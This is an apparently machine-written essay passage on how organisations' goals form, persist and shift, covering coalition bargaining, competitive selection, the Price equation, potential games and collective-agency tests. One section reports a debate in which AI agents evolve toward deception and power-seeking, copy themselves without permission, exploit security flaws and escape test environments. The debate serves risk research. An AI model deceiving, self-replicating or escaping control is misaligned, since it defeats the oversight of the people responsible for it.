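- Slack is the difference between the resources a firm has and what it must pay to keep everyone in. It may take the form of padded budgets, spare staff or generous deadlines.
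- Local decisions divide a problem among departments. Each deals with its own part and aims for an acceptable level of its own target, without working out the effects on the others.
- Sequential attention means dealing with conflicting goals one after another. A firm may respond to customers' complaints this quarter and to the cost of responding to them next quarter.

### A firm with three targets

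Suppose a company makes garden furniture on a single production line. Its sales department wants at least 95 per cent of orders to arrive on time. Its production department wants to switch the line from one product to another no more than four times a month, because every switch wastes a day. Its finance department wants no more than $2 million tied up in stock. Each of the company's three possible plans misses one target.

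| Plan | Orders on time | Switches a month | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build up stock | 96% | 2 | $3.0 million |
| Make customers wait | 88% | 4 | $1.0 million |
| Switch often | 98% | 9 | $1.5 million |

The company starts the year building up stock. Each quarter, the department whose target is being missed proposes the plan that scores best on its own measure, and the other managers agree because their own targets are being met. In the first quarter, finance complains about the stock and the company decides to make customers wait. In the second, sales complains about late orders and the company starts switching often. In the third, production complains about the switching and the company goes back to building up stock. In the fourth, finance complains again, and customers have to wait.

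No single ranking of the three plans fits these choices. The first quarter's decision would put making customers wait above building up stock, the second would put switching often above making customers wait, and the third would put building up stock above switching often. Together, they would rank building up stock above itself. The fourth quarter's decision repeats the first, so it is hard to say that the company simply changed its mind. Demand, costs and the departments' targets have been the same all year.

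A single ranking could still describe the company's choices if it included the company's history, so that the company always prefers the plan that answers the latest complaint, but this would only restate the managers' decision rule. Keeping three departments content could also be called the company's real goal. The chief executive may want that, but the example holds even if no one does.

An observer who knows the three targets and the order of complaints can still predict every decision. Each target also counts as a goal by the restoration test, because one department tries to bring the company back to it after every miss. The company therefore behaves in an orderly way without having a single aim.

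### How long a bargain holds

A second production line would end the cycle. The company could make chairs on one line and tables on the other, with few switches, little stock and prompt deliveries. The second line might stand idle half the time, and an efficiency consultant would probably recommend selling it. But while the company can afford this slack, all three departments meet their targets and nobody has to decide which target matters most. To an outsider, the company would seem to have a settled purpose.

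If sales fall and the company sells the line, the old conflict returns. The outsider might then say that the company had drifted from its goals, although each department wants what it wanted before. On the coalition view, a firm's goals may look most stable when it has enough money to avoid choosing between its departments' demands.

Slack also determines how large a fall in income the bargain can survive. Suppose a firm takes in $10 million a quarter and everyone it depends on would stay for a total of $9.2 million. Its slack is $0.8 million. If income falls to $9.5 million, the firm can cut padded budgets and leave the essential terms alone. If it falls to $9 million, the firm is $0.2 million short, and someone has to accept worse terms or leave. The firm may then drop a goal that mattered to the people with the least power to object.

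According to Kotlar and colleagues, behavioural theorists agree that firms launch products, enter markets and pursue mergers when performance falls short of their goals. This fits the coalition view, but one rational owner with a fixed aim would also try something new after a bad year. Better evidence for the coalition view would show that the same shortfall leads to different changes depending on who holds power in the coalition.

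A bargain can also end because the coalition changes. Kotlar and colleagues cite significant evidence that chief executives' goals depend on how much of the firm they own. They also describe founding families who want to keep control, look after relatives and pass on the family's values. If such a family sells its shares, a policy of employing relatives loses its main supporters, even if the business is doing well. Whether a firm's goals last therefore depends partly on whether their main supporters stay, as well as on how much money the firm has.

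### What the view explains badly

The coalition theory can be too flexible. If a firm keeps an unprofitable factory open, the theory can explain the factory as a side payment to local managers, and if the firm closes it, the theory can explain the closure as that slack running out. Testing such claims would require measuring slack beforehand. To do that, researchers would need to know the least that each member would accept, which members have good reason to hide when they are bargaining. Kotlar and colleagues also cite Linda Argote and Henrich Greve's observation that research on how bargaining forms a firm's goals is much less refined than research on firms as wholes.

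The view also does not easily explain goals that outlast everyone who bargained for them. Simon answers that the constraints belong to roles, so a new purchasing clerk inherits the old one's price limits. But if a limit can stay in force when the clerk, the manager and the directors would all prefer a different one, it is no longer obvious that only members have goals. Simon's account is then close to Pettit's, in which new members accept the decisions recorded in the minutes and keep acting on them. The two accounts would differ mainly over whether to call the inherited arrangement a goal of the group.

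Bargaining among members also does not easily explain why firms with quite different members behave alike. Kotlar and colleagues cite work by Greve suggesting that service firms are likely to put profitability ahead of size, while manufacturers may do the opposite. It seems more likely that this difference has something to do with the businesses they are in than that service firms happen to attract people who care more about profit, or give such people more power.

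## The view that competition sets a group's goals

Firms in the same line of business may have similar goals because firms with other goals have failed or stayed small. If so, the best way to predict a firm's operative goal is to look at what its surroundings reward, whether or not anyone in the firm wants it.

### Survival without intent

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that a firm cannot follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain. Each course of action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can say in advance which will be most profitable. One product might earn more on average but could ruin the company, while another would earn less at little risk. Firms that make profits still survive in the market and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to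 do.

Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be a day later, even though none of the travellers knew which road had petrol. If the petrol moved to another road, some of the travellers stranded there could set off again, so the pattern of traffic would change even though no one had changed route.

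The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used few workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, and an outsider might conclude that the industry had decided to automate.

Alchian thought that real firms copy what seems to have worked for others, such as a customary mark-up or advertising budget, rather than act at random. Sometimes they copy it badly and find something better as a result. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

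Long survival is weak evidence that a firm was doing anything right. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players' scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many similar companies started.

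### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's reply

Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend standard economics in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). The leaves of a tree grow roughly where they would if each leaf were seeking as much sunlight as possible, though leaves cannot seek anything. Friedman thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they maximised their returns. A firm might set its prices by habit or chance. If they matched the prices a well-informed maximiser would choose, the firm would prosper and expand. Otherwise, it would tend to lose resources.

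This goes further than Alchian's argument supports. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, and Alchian points out that the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. He also doubted that trial and error would lead firms to the best possible course, just as a short-sighted grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the pile, because it would first have to go down. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists credit Alchian's article with reviving their approach, yet mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation.

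Sidney Winter questioned Friedman's argument in the 1960s and developed an alternative with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). A bakery might happen to charge the most profitable price this year and use the profit to open a second shop. Good pricing becomes more common only if both shops keep charging that price. If the owner picks a new price at random every January, this year's price has no effect on what the larger bakery charges next year. The owner also has to reinvest the profit, and might prefer to spend it on something else.

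Nelson and Winter therefore gave routines, a firm's settled ways of doing things, the role that genes play in biology. They also noted that competition tests only the routines that circumstances call for. During a boom, a bank gains nothing from having an excellent plan for a financial crisis, and more reckless banks may grow faster. Even if the banks that survive the boom look like perfect maximisers, an economist cannot assume they will respond well to a crash.

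Winter's objection matters for the stability of group goals. If firms changed their goals every year, the growth of successful firms could not make any particular goal more common. So competition can shape the mix of goals in an industry through growth and failure only if individual firms hold on to theirs for a while. (Sociologists later built a theory of organisations on such inertia.)

### The Price equation

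The average goal in an industry can change because some firms outgrow others or because firms change what they do. George Price, an American scientist working in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two causes. Applied to the share of revenue that firms spend on a social mission, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

- z is the share of its revenue that a firm spends on the mission. The bar marks an average weighted by the firms' starting sizes, and Δz̄ is the change in the industry's average share, with the later average weighted by the sizes firms have reached by then.
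- w is a firm's growth factor, its revenue at the end of the period divided by its revenue at the start, and w̄ is the average growth factor.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and mission spending. It is negative if firms that spend more on the mission tend to grow more slowly. Divided by w̄, it gives the change through selection.
- Δz is the change in one firm's own mission share, and E again means an average weighted by starting size. Multiplying by w gives more weight to firms that have grown. Divided by w̄, this term gives the change within members.

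Suppose that half of an industry, measured by revenue, spends 10 per cent of its revenue on a mission and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other half spends nothing on it and grows by 15 per cent. No firm changes its policy, so the change within members is zero. In the first year the average growth factor is 1.10 and the covariance is −0.0025. Dividing the covariance by the growth factor gives −0.0023, so average mission spending falls from 5 per cent to about 4.8 per cent. After twenty years it is about 1.4 per cent.

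| | Start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of firms with the mission | $50 million | $133 million |
| Revenue of firms without it | $50 million | $818 million |
| Total mission spending | $5 million | $13 million |
| Mission spending as a share of all revenue | 5% | 1.4% |

Every firm in this industry has a stable goal. Mission spending has more than doubled in dollars, but it has fallen below a twentieth of the industry's revenue, so a government that relied on the industry to spend that share could no longer count on it.

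The same fall could happen without selection. If all the firms grew at the same rate and those with the mission gradually cut their spending on it from 10 per cent of revenue to 2.8, the industry average would also end at 1.4 per cent. As with the hospital board, the remedy depends on the cause. If firms had made cuts, a campaigner could try to persuade them to reverse them. In the original example, the campaigner would have to convert the rivals of the firms with the mission or change what makes those rivals grow.

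The equation holds for any data in which each firm at the end can be matched with one at the start, so it cannot show why firms with a mission grow more slowly. They might be spending money on the mission that their rivals invest, or they might work in poorer towns. The result also depends heavily on the size of the gap in growth rates. If firms with a mission grew by 14 per cent a year instead of 5, average mission spending would still be about 4.6 per cent after twenty years.

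### Outcomes that no competitor wants

Competition can also change what each competitor does. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from any one farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run filters, each earns $700. If one farmer switches their filter off, they earn $999 while the others earn $699, so the others follow. Once all the filters are off, nobody earns anything.

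Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Competitors can each gain by sacrificing something they value, but once they have all done so, they are no better off than before. He uses Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice children, as a poetic name for whatever seems to be in charge. The family that drove to Abilene would have stayed at home if they had told one another the truth. The farmers need an agreement that somebody enforces, because even if they all said they wanted a clean lake, each would still gain by switching off the filter.

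*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour and suggests trying 95 per cent instead. If that means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, the farmers on this lake would still have no reason to use the filter. It costs $300 and would be worth about $51 to each of them, $1 for their own farm and $50 for the other 999. They would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents for the filter to be worth its cost. If filters were cheaper, a little concern for neighbours might be enough.

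The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process carries on much as before whichever agents perform its parts. Critch gives wars and economies as examples. In one of his stories, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and then let it manage their staff, because companies that do so close deals faster. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. They go on expanding production and use up resources that people need to live, although nobody in the story chose that outcome.

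This web behaves as if production were its goal. If one firm slowed production to protect a river, its customers would buy from another, so output would recover without any firm trying to restore it. That makes the web harder to redirect than an organisation with a board, because it has no meeting where someone could propose a different purpose.

It is less clear why the web would harm its owners, since an automated firm that faithfully served its shareholders would presumably stop before poisoning their water. The fish farms suggest an answer, because each farmer there is faithfully serving their own interests. But shareholders who see the danger can also vote for regulation, so the story works only if they notice too late or fail to agree. Critch offers this possible course of events as a reason for research.

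### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Each has a counterpart among firms:

- Variation: firms differ in what they pursue. If every firm in the industry spent 10 per cent on the mission, growth could not change the average until one of them broke ranks or a newcomer arrived.
- Inheritance: a firm keeps its policy as it grows, or other firms copy it.
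- Differential growth: firms with some policies grow faster or fail less often than firms with others.

Lewontin wrote about survival and reproduction, while a successful firm usually grows rather than reproducing. This difference may not matter much. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

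High profits weaken selection. A drug company with a valuable patent can pay for a mission with money that would otherwise go to its owners and still have enough to expand. Even the slow-growing firms in the worked example earn enough to survive by Alchian's standard. They become less important only relative to their rivals. If each were the only hospital in its county, it might not lose any patients when hospitals elsewhere grew faster.

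Copying has a more complicated effect. A profitable practice that is hard to observe or imitate spreads only as fast as the firms that already have it can grow, but rivals may adopt an easily copied one within months. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that extensive copying between competitors makes markets resemble natural selection only loosely, because it mixes lines of descent. But this gives a firm's mission little protection. If the firm copies a rival's decision to drop the mission, the industry's average commitment to it still falls, and the fall appears in the Price equation as a change within members.

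Regulators and customers can also change which firms grow. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer in a fiercely competitive industry, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. This pressure works best when customers can see the failures. Passengers hear about a crash, but a hospital's patients may never learn how many poor people it turned away.

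### The dispute over AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many systems, they differ in how well they do, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. He expects companies and governments to adopt the AI agents that best help them beat their rivals, and thinks those agents will tend to deceive and seek power.

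Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions, but deny that this makes selfish systems likely. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They call a population domesticated while people control its breeding and feral once it breeds by itself. AI systems remain domesticated because developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal ones.

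The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), they similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But they think breeding itself could erode control, because developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to manage. A summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that imperfect controls favour whatever can get round them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

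Müller and colleagues also object that models anyone can download and modify have no central breeder. Companies may select for docility, while downstream platforms select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that thousands of independent farmers bred medieval crops, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. He also notes that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. That comparison is not very reassuring about AI agents, since a chess program can only move pieces on a board, while an agent may have access to servers and money.

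In July 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that developers can test complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to do so without permission. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders also worked from outward behaviour for thousands of years. More fundamentally, he argued that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone, so it lacks the feedback that gives genes their "interests".

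A reader of that essay objected that a system running OpenAI models had already broken out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident counts against Boudry's description of today's AI systems as totally domesticated. But an escape alone does not amount to evolution, because selection also requires copies that persist, differ from one another and pass on their differences.

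Boudry's claim about feedback also holds only for some arrangements. A business could run hundreds of agents, shut down those that lose money and copy the instructions of those that earn most. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experimental market built on that principle. If lying to customers raised an agent's earnings in such a business, the instructions that led to lying would spread, even if neither the agents nor the owner had set out to deceive anyone.

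Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild, and they disagree mainly about how close that danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until someone makes it measurable. One way to do this is with the Price equation. A business that recorded which agents it copied, and how often each had deceived a customer, could use the equation to calculate whether deception was spreading through copying or through changes to agents it already had.

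## Does treating a group as one agent predict what it does?

Moen expects an observer who treats a group as one agent to predict the group's behaviour poorly, while Pettit expects the observer to do well in many cases. An experiment could settle part of this dispute if the observer wrote down a goal for the group, used it to forecast how the group would respond to a change, and compared the forecast with what happened. The forecast has to come first because anyone can find a goal that fits behaviour they have already seen.

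### Fitting a goal after the fact

Economists represent a goal by a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. The easiest function to fit is a constant one. If a hospital is described as valuing every outcome equally, all its options are equally good, so any action fits the description. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that such a function makes no false predictions, but also no informative ones.

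Less trivial functions are also easy to find. Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function fits any finite list of purchases that passes a consistency test, which roughly rules out preferences that run in a circle. Economists now give similar tests to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model may pass and still lack a stable utility function, because the results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject. A hospital's budgets might likewise look consistent for ten years and then stop doing so under a new chair.

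Behaviour depends on an agent's skill as well as its goal. Ozyx may have wanted profit and planned badly, or wanted harmony among its managers and planned well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot separate an agent's goals from its planning errors using behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations. The observer has to assume something about the agent that no observation can supply. This is a serious problem for a consultant who wants to help Ozyx get what it wants. It matters less for prediction, because explanations that agree on what Ozyx would do in every situation give the same forecasts.

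A goal can also predict behaviour only partly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's stance into a score for how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If it does so four times out of five, it scores 0.19, and if it moves at random, it scores zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's position would predict its movements just as well. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, so a long record can give more evidence of a goal than a single choice.

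### A goal that neither firm has

A goal can predict a group's behaviour well even if nobody in the group has that goal. Suppose two firms bottle the same mineral water, and each chooses its own output, q₁ for firm 1 and q₂ for firm 2. After subtracting costs, the price is $12 minus their total output, so firm 1 earns q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂) and firm 2 earns q₂ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

If firm 2 produces 4, firm 1 earns $15 by producing 3, $16 by producing 4 and $15 by producing 5. Its best choice is therefore 4, and firm 2's best choice is also 4 if firm 1 produces 4. When both produce 4, they earn $32 between them. They could earn $36 if each produced 3, but then either firm could gain by producing more.

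An observer who thought that the pair wanted to maximise their joint profit would therefore predict too little output. The pair behaves instead as if it were maximising

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − (q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂)

When either firm changes its output, P changes by the same amount as that firm's profit does. Suppose both firms start with an output of 3, then firm 1 moves to 4, and then firm 2 does too.

| Outputs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Joint profit | P |
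|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 and 3 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 47 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 48 |

Firm 1 gains $2 from its move and P rises by 2. Firm 2 then gains $1 and P rises by 1, reaching its maximum. Joint profit falls at both steps. P equals joint profit plus the product of the two outputs, which would be an odd goal to have, and neither firm needs to know about P for this to happen.

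P also predicts how the firms will respond to changes. If the government taxes both firms $3 a unit, the 12 in the formula becomes a 9, and P is highest when each firm produces 3. Two self-interested firms would produce these amounts, whereas firms maximising joint profit would produce 4.5 in total. If only firm 1 pays the tax, P correctly predicts that firm 1 will produce 2 and firm 2 will produce 5. P also passes the restoration test for a goal. If a strike cut firm 1's output to 1, the firms would adjust to each other after it ended until both were producing 4 again.

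But both firms would prefer to stop maximising P. If they merged, they could produce 6 in total and raise their joint profit from $32 to $36. Assuming that they maximise joint profit, rather than P, would then predict their output, even though the owners had wanted profit all along. P is an as-if goal that results from the two firms deciding separately.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied games with such a function in 1996 and called them potential games. Players in these games may be in considerable conflict and still respond to incentives as though they shared a payoff (Yildiz, 2024, *Potential Games*).

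### Groups that go round in circles

Some groups have no such function. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would gain by turning their coin over, and after four such turns the coins show the same sides as at the start. A function that rose with every gain would therefore need two different values for the same pair of sides, which is impossible. The furniture company's choice among three plans cycled in a similar way.

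Most games lie between these extremes. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows how to split any game with a finite number of players and choices into three parts. The method uses a diagram with a point for every combination of the players' choices. An arrow joins any two points that differ in only one player's choice, and its size is what that player would gain by switching.

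- The potential part works like a hillside. Every point has a height, and each arrow shows how far a player would climb by moving.
- The harmonic part consists of arrows that run round in loops, as in matching pennies.
- The nonstrategic part is whatever a player gains or loses regardless of their own choice. If smoke from a factory costs a neighbouring hotel $1,000 a day whatever the hotel does, the hotel is poorer but has no reason to act differently. This part leaves no arrows on the map.

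The larger the potential part is compared with the harmonic part, the more the players act as if they had a common goal. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a score from 0 to 1 in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*. Matching pennies scores 0, while the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other but would both do better by staying silent, scores 1. They also simulated players repeatedly adjusting their choices in randomly generated games. The players rarely settled down in games that scored below 0.4, but mostly did in games that scored above 0.6.

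The average score fell as Bichler and colleagues added players or options, which suggests that a large group with random interests is unlikely to act as if it had one goal. Interests within organisations are not random, however, and an organisation's rules can make a difference. In the same experiments, automated bidders settled into stable behaviour in ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays, but not in auctions where the losers also had to pay their bids. A group with a high score can still do badly, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the suspects score 1 but end up betraying each other.

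### When a group responds as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a more general test of whether a group is an agent. Suppose drug prices rise and an observer wants to predict how much a hospital will spend. The observer could predict each department's response and add up the results, or treat the hospital as one agent with a utility function and predict that agent's response. If the two methods give the same answer for every change the observer wants to consider, the hospital counts as a collective agent with respect to those changes. It might respond as one agent to drug prices but not to a new pay scale that sets its departments against one another. To exclude trivial cases such as constant utility functions, the test also requires that the agent behave differently in at least two situations.

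They apply the test to a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. One part, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims at the reward itself. A firm could work the same way if a salesperson always visited the region an analyst rated highest, and the analyst earned a bonus only for accurate forecasts. If customers in the north began to buy more, the analyst would raise the forecast for the north and the salesperson would go there, although neither earned anything from sales.

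Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, in a simple one-step version, the actor and critic together respond exactly as a single reward-maximising agent would, provided the critic predicts as well as possible. In a firm where an analyst plays the critic's role, if the analyst's figures were a year out of date, the firm would seem to be pursuing last year's sales.

Treating a group as one agent can give the wrong prediction even when its members share a goal. Suppose two colleagues can each use old or new software, and their work is worth 1 if both use the old, 2 if both use the new and nothing if they differ. A single agent would choose the new software for both. But if both colleagues already use the old software, neither can improve matters by switching alone, so they may stay with it indefinitely. They would both switch, as the single-agent view predicts, if each assumed the other would follow.

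Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that some groups cannot be agents in any informative sense. If each member follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens in the rest of the system, so does the group. For example, a hospital's fire doors all shut when the alarm sounds, and they would still shut if this began to trap patients. The doors are therefore not pursuing the patients' safety, though the engineers who would reprogram them may be. The theorem assumes that the description of the group distinguishes between any situations that its members can tell apart. Jørgensen and colleagues hope such results could help rule out secret cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other.

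### Five countries and a thousand citizens

In practice, the two methods of prediction will rarely agree perfectly, so Jørgensen and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how far apart they were. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point, but also suffered from pollution worldwide. Each country chose how much to pollute by one of three voting rules:

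- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Payments give every citizen a reason to be honest.
- Under median voting, the country chooses the level preferred by the citizen in the middle.
- Under a random dictatorship, the country draws one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

The researchers then changed how much citizens benefited from pollution, as a tax might. They trained a neural network to summarise the effect on each country as a change in a single utility function, and used these functions to predict how much the five countries would pollute. They tested the predictions on 500 changes not used in training, and compared them with a forecast that pollution would stay the same.

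| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error when predicting no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was almost certain in advance. The citizens' utility functions all have the same mathematical form, and adding them up gives another function of that form, so a country that maximises the total is the kind of agent the researchers were looking for. The median result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that one function would describe the country so well. But it may depend on the size of the group. The smallest country had 99 citizens, so if the median voter changed their mind, the new median voter would probably have similar views, whereas on a board of five trustees the new median member might want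 something very different.

The model failed on the random dictatorship because it could not predict who would win the draw. An observer who knew the winner could predict the country's behaviour well by treating the country as that citizen. In that sense the country always has a clear goal, but the goal may change with every draw.

The simulation does not refute Moen's claim that observers do better by looking at the members, because the researchers compared the group model only with a forecast of no change. Looking at the members could not have done worse than the group model here, since the researchers calculated the correct answers from the members' preferences. The voters also had no reason to lie under either of the rules that worked, so the strategic voting that worries Moen did not arise. The 500 changes were new, but they were of the same kind and size as those used in training, so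 a model that predicts the response to small taxes well might still fail to predict the response to a war.

### Coordination among language models

Looking for a group's utility function requires some idea of what the group might want. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead starts by asking whether the members' behaviour fits together at all, using a guessing game for ten LLM agents. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see each other's guesses and do not know how many other players there are. If all ten raise their guesses by one, the total rises by ten, so agents that behave identically tend to overshoot in one direction and then the other. To succeed, some have to change their guesses while others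 keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adapt to complement them.

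Riedl's measure distinguishes between redundancy, which is information that several members each provide, and synergy, which is information that they provide only together. For example, suppose two switches control a light that is on when exactly one switch is up. You can't tell whether the light is on by looking at one switch, but you can by looking at both. In the guessing game, Riedl measured how much information about two agents' next guesses could be obtained only by considering their current guesses together, and compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data.

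About 32 per cent of the groups showed significant synergy, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Riedl also tested whether a group's total error predicted its own future better than the individual guesses did. Only 3.5 per cent of groups passed this test individually, although the pooled result was highly significant. These results are good evidence that some groups coordinate, but weaker evidence that a typical group does.

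The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition. The agents were also more likely to settle into different roles, such as consistently guessing high or low. But the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both tended to do better. Riedl found similar patterns in three other models, but groups using a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting.

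Some results depended on how Riedl analysed the data. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the groups told to think about others failed one test for synergy but were the only ones to pass a stricter version. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that none of the several proposed definitions of synergy is best for every purpose. Calculating synergy in full is also impractical for groups of six or more, so researchers usually look at pairs or triplets.

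Synergy is different from having a goal. Ten identical agents could respond to every change as one agent would, and so pass Jørgensen and colleagues' test, but they would show no synergy because copies provide only redundant information. Riedl's measure is therefore better at detecting whether members depend on one another than at identifying what they are trying to do.

It may still help explain why some goals last. Riedl and Rosas argue that redundancy makes a system robust, while the loss of one part can destroy synergy. If every trustee of a hospital knows and supports its policy on free care, the policy should survive a resignation. If the policy depends on a treasurer and a medical director who keep each other in check, losing either person could end it.

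### Testing real organisations

The results for the bottling firms and the simulated countries suggest that group agency comes in degrees and depends on the decision rule. A merger or a new way of voting can change how well a single goal predicts what a group does, even if its members' own goals stay the same. To test this in real organisations, researchers would need records of what individual members wanted, what the group decided and how it responded to outside events.

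Central bank committees are a good first case because they meet often and make decisions that are easy to measure. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, modelled four ways a committee might set interest rates. It might require a large majority for any change, let the chair control the agenda, let the chair decide alone, or follow its median member. They fitted these models to the decisions of five central banks, including the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England.

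A test of group agency could use similar data. Researchers would use a committee's decisions up to a certain date to estimate one goal for the whole committee and a separate goal for each member. Keeping these estimates fixed, they would make three forecasts of what the committee would do after the next shock, such as a jump in oil prices. One would assume no change, one would treat the committee as a single agent, and one would combine the members' goals through the voting rule. If the single-agent forecast did best, that would be strong evidence against Moen. If it only matched the forecast based on members, the committee's goal would be a convenient summary of the members' goals. Votes can hide disagreement, but the Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years, which show what members argued before they voted.

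Researchers would also want cases in which the decision rule changed while the economy and the bank's task stayed much the same. Israel, the case study in *Collective Versus Individual Decisionmaking*, may be one. A 2010 law moved interest-rate decisions there from the governor alone to a committee.

Most hospitals and charities keep no comparable records. Researchers would have to survey trustees privately before they voted, then follow the budget through an event such as a cut in Medicaid payments. Teams of LLM agents are much easier to study because researchers can rerun the same team under a different voting rule and keep every message, but the results might not apply to trustees. If the forecasts for either kind of group began to fail, the timing would suggest when the group's goal had shifted. Researchers could then estimate the members' goals again to see whether any of those had changed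 too.

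## Can a group's goals change when no member's do?

A group's goal can shift even when every member still wants what they wanted before. On the five-member hospital board, free care could fall because two trustees took over a committee or because one retired. A group's ordinary way of making decisions can also shift its goal, even if all its members are honest and know what they want.

### The order of votes

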